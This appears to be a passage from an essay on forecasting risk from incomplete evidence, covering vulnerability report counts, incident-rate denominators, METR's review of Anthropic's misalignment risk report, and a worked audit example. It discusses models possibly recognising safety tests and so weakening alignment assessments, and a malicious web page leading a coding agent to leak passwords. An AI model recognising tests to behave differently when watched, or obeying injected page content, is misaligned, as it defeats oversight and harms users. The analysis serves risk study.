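A question such as "Will this company disclose a security incident by June?" is about reports, which are much rarer than failures. Suppose the chance of a failure is 30%, the chance that somebody detects it by June is 50%, and the chance that they then publish it is 40%. The chance of a report is then only 6%. If June passes without one, the probability of a failure falls only from 30% to about 26%, so a forecaster who correctly expected no report has learned little about whether the system failed.

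The same reasoning applies to counts:

expected reports = failures × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose 1,000 failures occur in one year. People detect 10% of them and publish half of those, which gives 50 reports. The next year 800 failures occur, but people detect 25% and publish 60% of those, which gives 120 reports. Reports have more than doubled even though failures have fallen by a fifth. This calculation also leaves out false positives, which made up nearly all of Amazon's million reports of abuse images.

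### The surge in software vulnerabilities

The number of known software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* counts about 40,000 for 2024 and 48,185 for 2025 in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of such flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

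Forecasters had expected a much smaller rise. *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026) gave a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. By the middle of the year FIRST, an association of security response teams, was projecting roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which attributes the increase to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. At the average pace up to mid-November, the year would end with about 114,000, far above both central figures but just inside the original interval.

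None of these numbers is a forecast of how many flaws software contains. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, which mainly suggests better detection. The count could have doubled whether the number of flaws rose or fell. The chance that a flaw is found and published would have had to rise to about 1.7 times its earlier level if the number of flaws rose by 20%, or to 2.5 times if it fell by 20%.

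Publishing existing findings could by itself cause another surge. Project Glasswing gives a limited group of organisations access to a powerful Anthropic model for finding vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from the project, but only 126 had been published in the catalogue. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may be waiting for a fix. If 10,000 of them entered the catalogue next year, the total would jump even if programmers had made no new errors.

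The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% as the total roughly doubled, so the number exploited also doubled, from about 670 to 1,400. If attackers had had no use for any of the additional vulnerabilities, the share would have roughly halved. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year fit this pattern. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

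Counts of exploited vulnerabilities include only exploitation that someone has detected and reported, so they don't measure attacks directly. VulnCheck counted 422 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, and Trend Micro puts the exploited share well under 1%. The law can skew the figures further. Sistany (2026) points out in *After Cheap Discovery* that the EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, which began in September 2026, apply when someone actively exploits a vulnerability. A company that knowingly ships a product with a serious flaw has no duty under the act to report the flaw until an attacker exploits it. Authorities are therefore more likely to learn of exploited flaws than of equally serious unexploited ones.

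A published flaw may also remain unfixed. Sistany cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Finding more flaws makes software safer only if repairs keep up, so a forecaster interested in safety would do better to predict the number of unfixed flaws in use than the number of catalogue entries.

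### Counts without denominators

A count of AI incidents is even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many opportunities for harm there were. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives four possible reasons for a doubling of reported harms: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or people use AI twice as much. More frequent failures might call for stricter rules, while a doubling in use might mean that the technology is as safe as before.

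Self-driving cars are an exception because regulators can count both crashes and miles driven. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. A rise in discrimination cases could therefore reflect worse software or more applicants.

Even with good records, the choice of denominator can change the answer. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers using model outputs, AI-assisted clinical decisions or patient encounters in which an AI system is active as the denominator. Suppose two hospitals each record 12 harmful events. The first has 10,000 patient encounters and 1.2 million model outputs, and the second has 20,000 encounters and 600,000 outputs. The first hospital has twice the second's rate of harmful events per encounter but half its rate per output. Neither rate shows whether AI caused the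 harm, which would require a comparison with similar patients treated without AI.

In Anthropic's searches for cybersecurity incidents, the incident rate depended heavily on which transcripts were counted. Its July search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search included many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely, such as non-cyber evaluations, so the difference does not show that Claude became safer. Anthropic explains that all four incidents occurred in tests built by one evaluation partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions said it had no access. The best denominator for predicting another incident would be the number of cybersecurity tests with accidental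 internet access, but neither total measures this.

Companies can also improve a ratio by changing what they count. Sistany discusses the share of identified vulnerabilities that a company fixes before releasing a product. A company that identifies 100 and fixes 60 scores 60%. If it narrows its scan, identifies only the 70 easiest to find, and fixes 55 of them, it scores 79%, although the product has five more unfixed flaws. Sistany therefore recommends publishing the scope of the scan alongside the ratio.

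### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, including misalignment, which broadly means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and agreed that the risk was low, but its review gives forecasters less reassurance than that rating suggests.

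Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that the public version left out. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but such a review is unlikely to reveal a failure that Anthropic's own tests missed.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A forecaster should therefore not carry that conclusion over to Anthropic's next generation of models, which may be more capable. If there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is 0.3%. If a more capable model raises the second figure to 20%, the risk becomes 6%, even though the evidence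 about alignment has not changed.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March. Its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was over the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. The assessment would be less sensitive if models could recognise the tests.

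This concern is more serious because it could weaken more than one of Anthropic's arguments at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on four arguments and draws no conclusion stronger than "unlikely" from any one of them. The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models and the results of its alignment tests. If each argument independently halved the odds, the four together would reduce a 30% probability to under 3%. But if models can recognise tests, both the good record of earlier models and the good test results of current ones are less convincing. If the four arguments together halved the odds only once, the probability would be 18%. The report lists among its limitations the possibility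 that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR's agreement still provides some information, because METR does not always agree. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the misalignment risk in August was higher than "low". If METR would agree with Anthropic 95% of the time when the rating was right and 55% when it was wrong, its agreement lowers that chance to 6%. The 55% is a guess, but it should be fairly high for a reviewer who doubts that the methods would detect a problem.

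The withheld examples led METR to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report should therefore lower their opinion of the monitoring after reading the review, even without knowing what the examples were. They should also be more cautious about evidence that Anthropic chooses to publish in future, though one case does not establish that the company hides bad news.

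Redactions made for commercial reasons should barely change a forecast, because those reasons could apply whether the risk was high or low. METR had much fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's judgement, and METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a related review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's models as of July 15, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

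Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, thinks publishing it would also help readers distinguish rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Forecasters would then rely less on guesses such as the 55% above.

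### Developers that nobody has reviewed

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. Many other developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, did not take part. Could a forecaster use METR's conclusion about Anthropic to judge a developer that has had no such review?

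There is a reasonable case for applying audit findings to unaudited developers. METR's main reason for agreeing was that Anthropic's models had limited capabilities. That reason should also apply to a developer whose models are no more capable, which forecasters can partly check with public tests. Developers also use similar training methods, so evidence that a method did not produce severe misalignment at one company is some evidence about the others.

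But a developer with weaker models may still give them more freedom, monitor them less or release them in a form that anyone can modify. Anthropic is also unusual in having written a detailed report and shown an outside reviewer the internal version. Even so, according to the commentary on its risk report, the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which led it to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. A developer that checks its controls less often could have longer gaps without knowing it.

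The argument from limited capabilities applies to other developers better than any conclusion about alignment or safeguards does. METR's doubts also apply more easily than its reassurance, because if Anthropic's evidence is not enough to confidently rule out misalignment, outsiders have even less reason to be confident about a developer that publishes almost nothing.

The net effect on a forecast may be small or even unfavourable. Suppose the forecaster also started with a 10% chance that the risk at an unreviewed developer was higher than "low". With a correlation of 0.5 between the two companies, the drop from 10% to 6% for Anthropic lowers the other developer's figure to 8%. If having no review has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as silence did in the first example, the figure then rises to about 12%, slightly higher than before Anthropic's favourable review.

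### Making a forecast

A forecaster can combine these methods in five steps. Suppose a coding agent has passed one outside audit, and the question is whether a malicious web page can make it leak a customer's passwords.

1. Name the target. Specify the version of the agent, the safeguards in use and what counts as a leak. Decide whether the forecast is about the failure itself or about a public report of it, and if it is about a rate, choose the denominator.
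2. List the selection routes. Find out who chose the agent for audit, whether the developer could have withheld a bad result and how many other audits it commissioned. Consider how outsiders would have learned of a leak if there had been one.
3. State the sensitivity. If the auditors tried few malicious pages, or the agent could recognise the test, a range of 0.3 to 0.7 might be more honest than a single figure of 0.5.
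4. Give a range. If the probability before the audit was 20% to 40%, combining the most favourable assumptions gives 7% and combining the least favourable gives 32%. The central estimate is still 18%.
5. Say which new audit would move the forecast most. For each possible audit, work out the chance that it finds a failure and what the forecast would be after either result.

The table does this for three audits, starting from the central estimate of 18%. It assumes that none of them produces false positives and that each audit's misses are unrelated to those of the first one.

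| New audit | Chance of finding a failure | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, sensitivity 0.5 | 9% | 100% | 10% | 15 points |
| Same agent, sensitivity 0.9 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 26 points |
| Similar developer's agent, sensitivity 0.9, correlation 0.5 | 21% | 48% | 9% | 13 points |

The more sensitive audit of the same agent is the most informative, although the audit of the similar developer is more likely to find something. Repeating the original audit could be worth much less than 15 points, because auditors who reused the same malicious pages would probably miss the same leaks. Another clean result would then hardly change the forecast.
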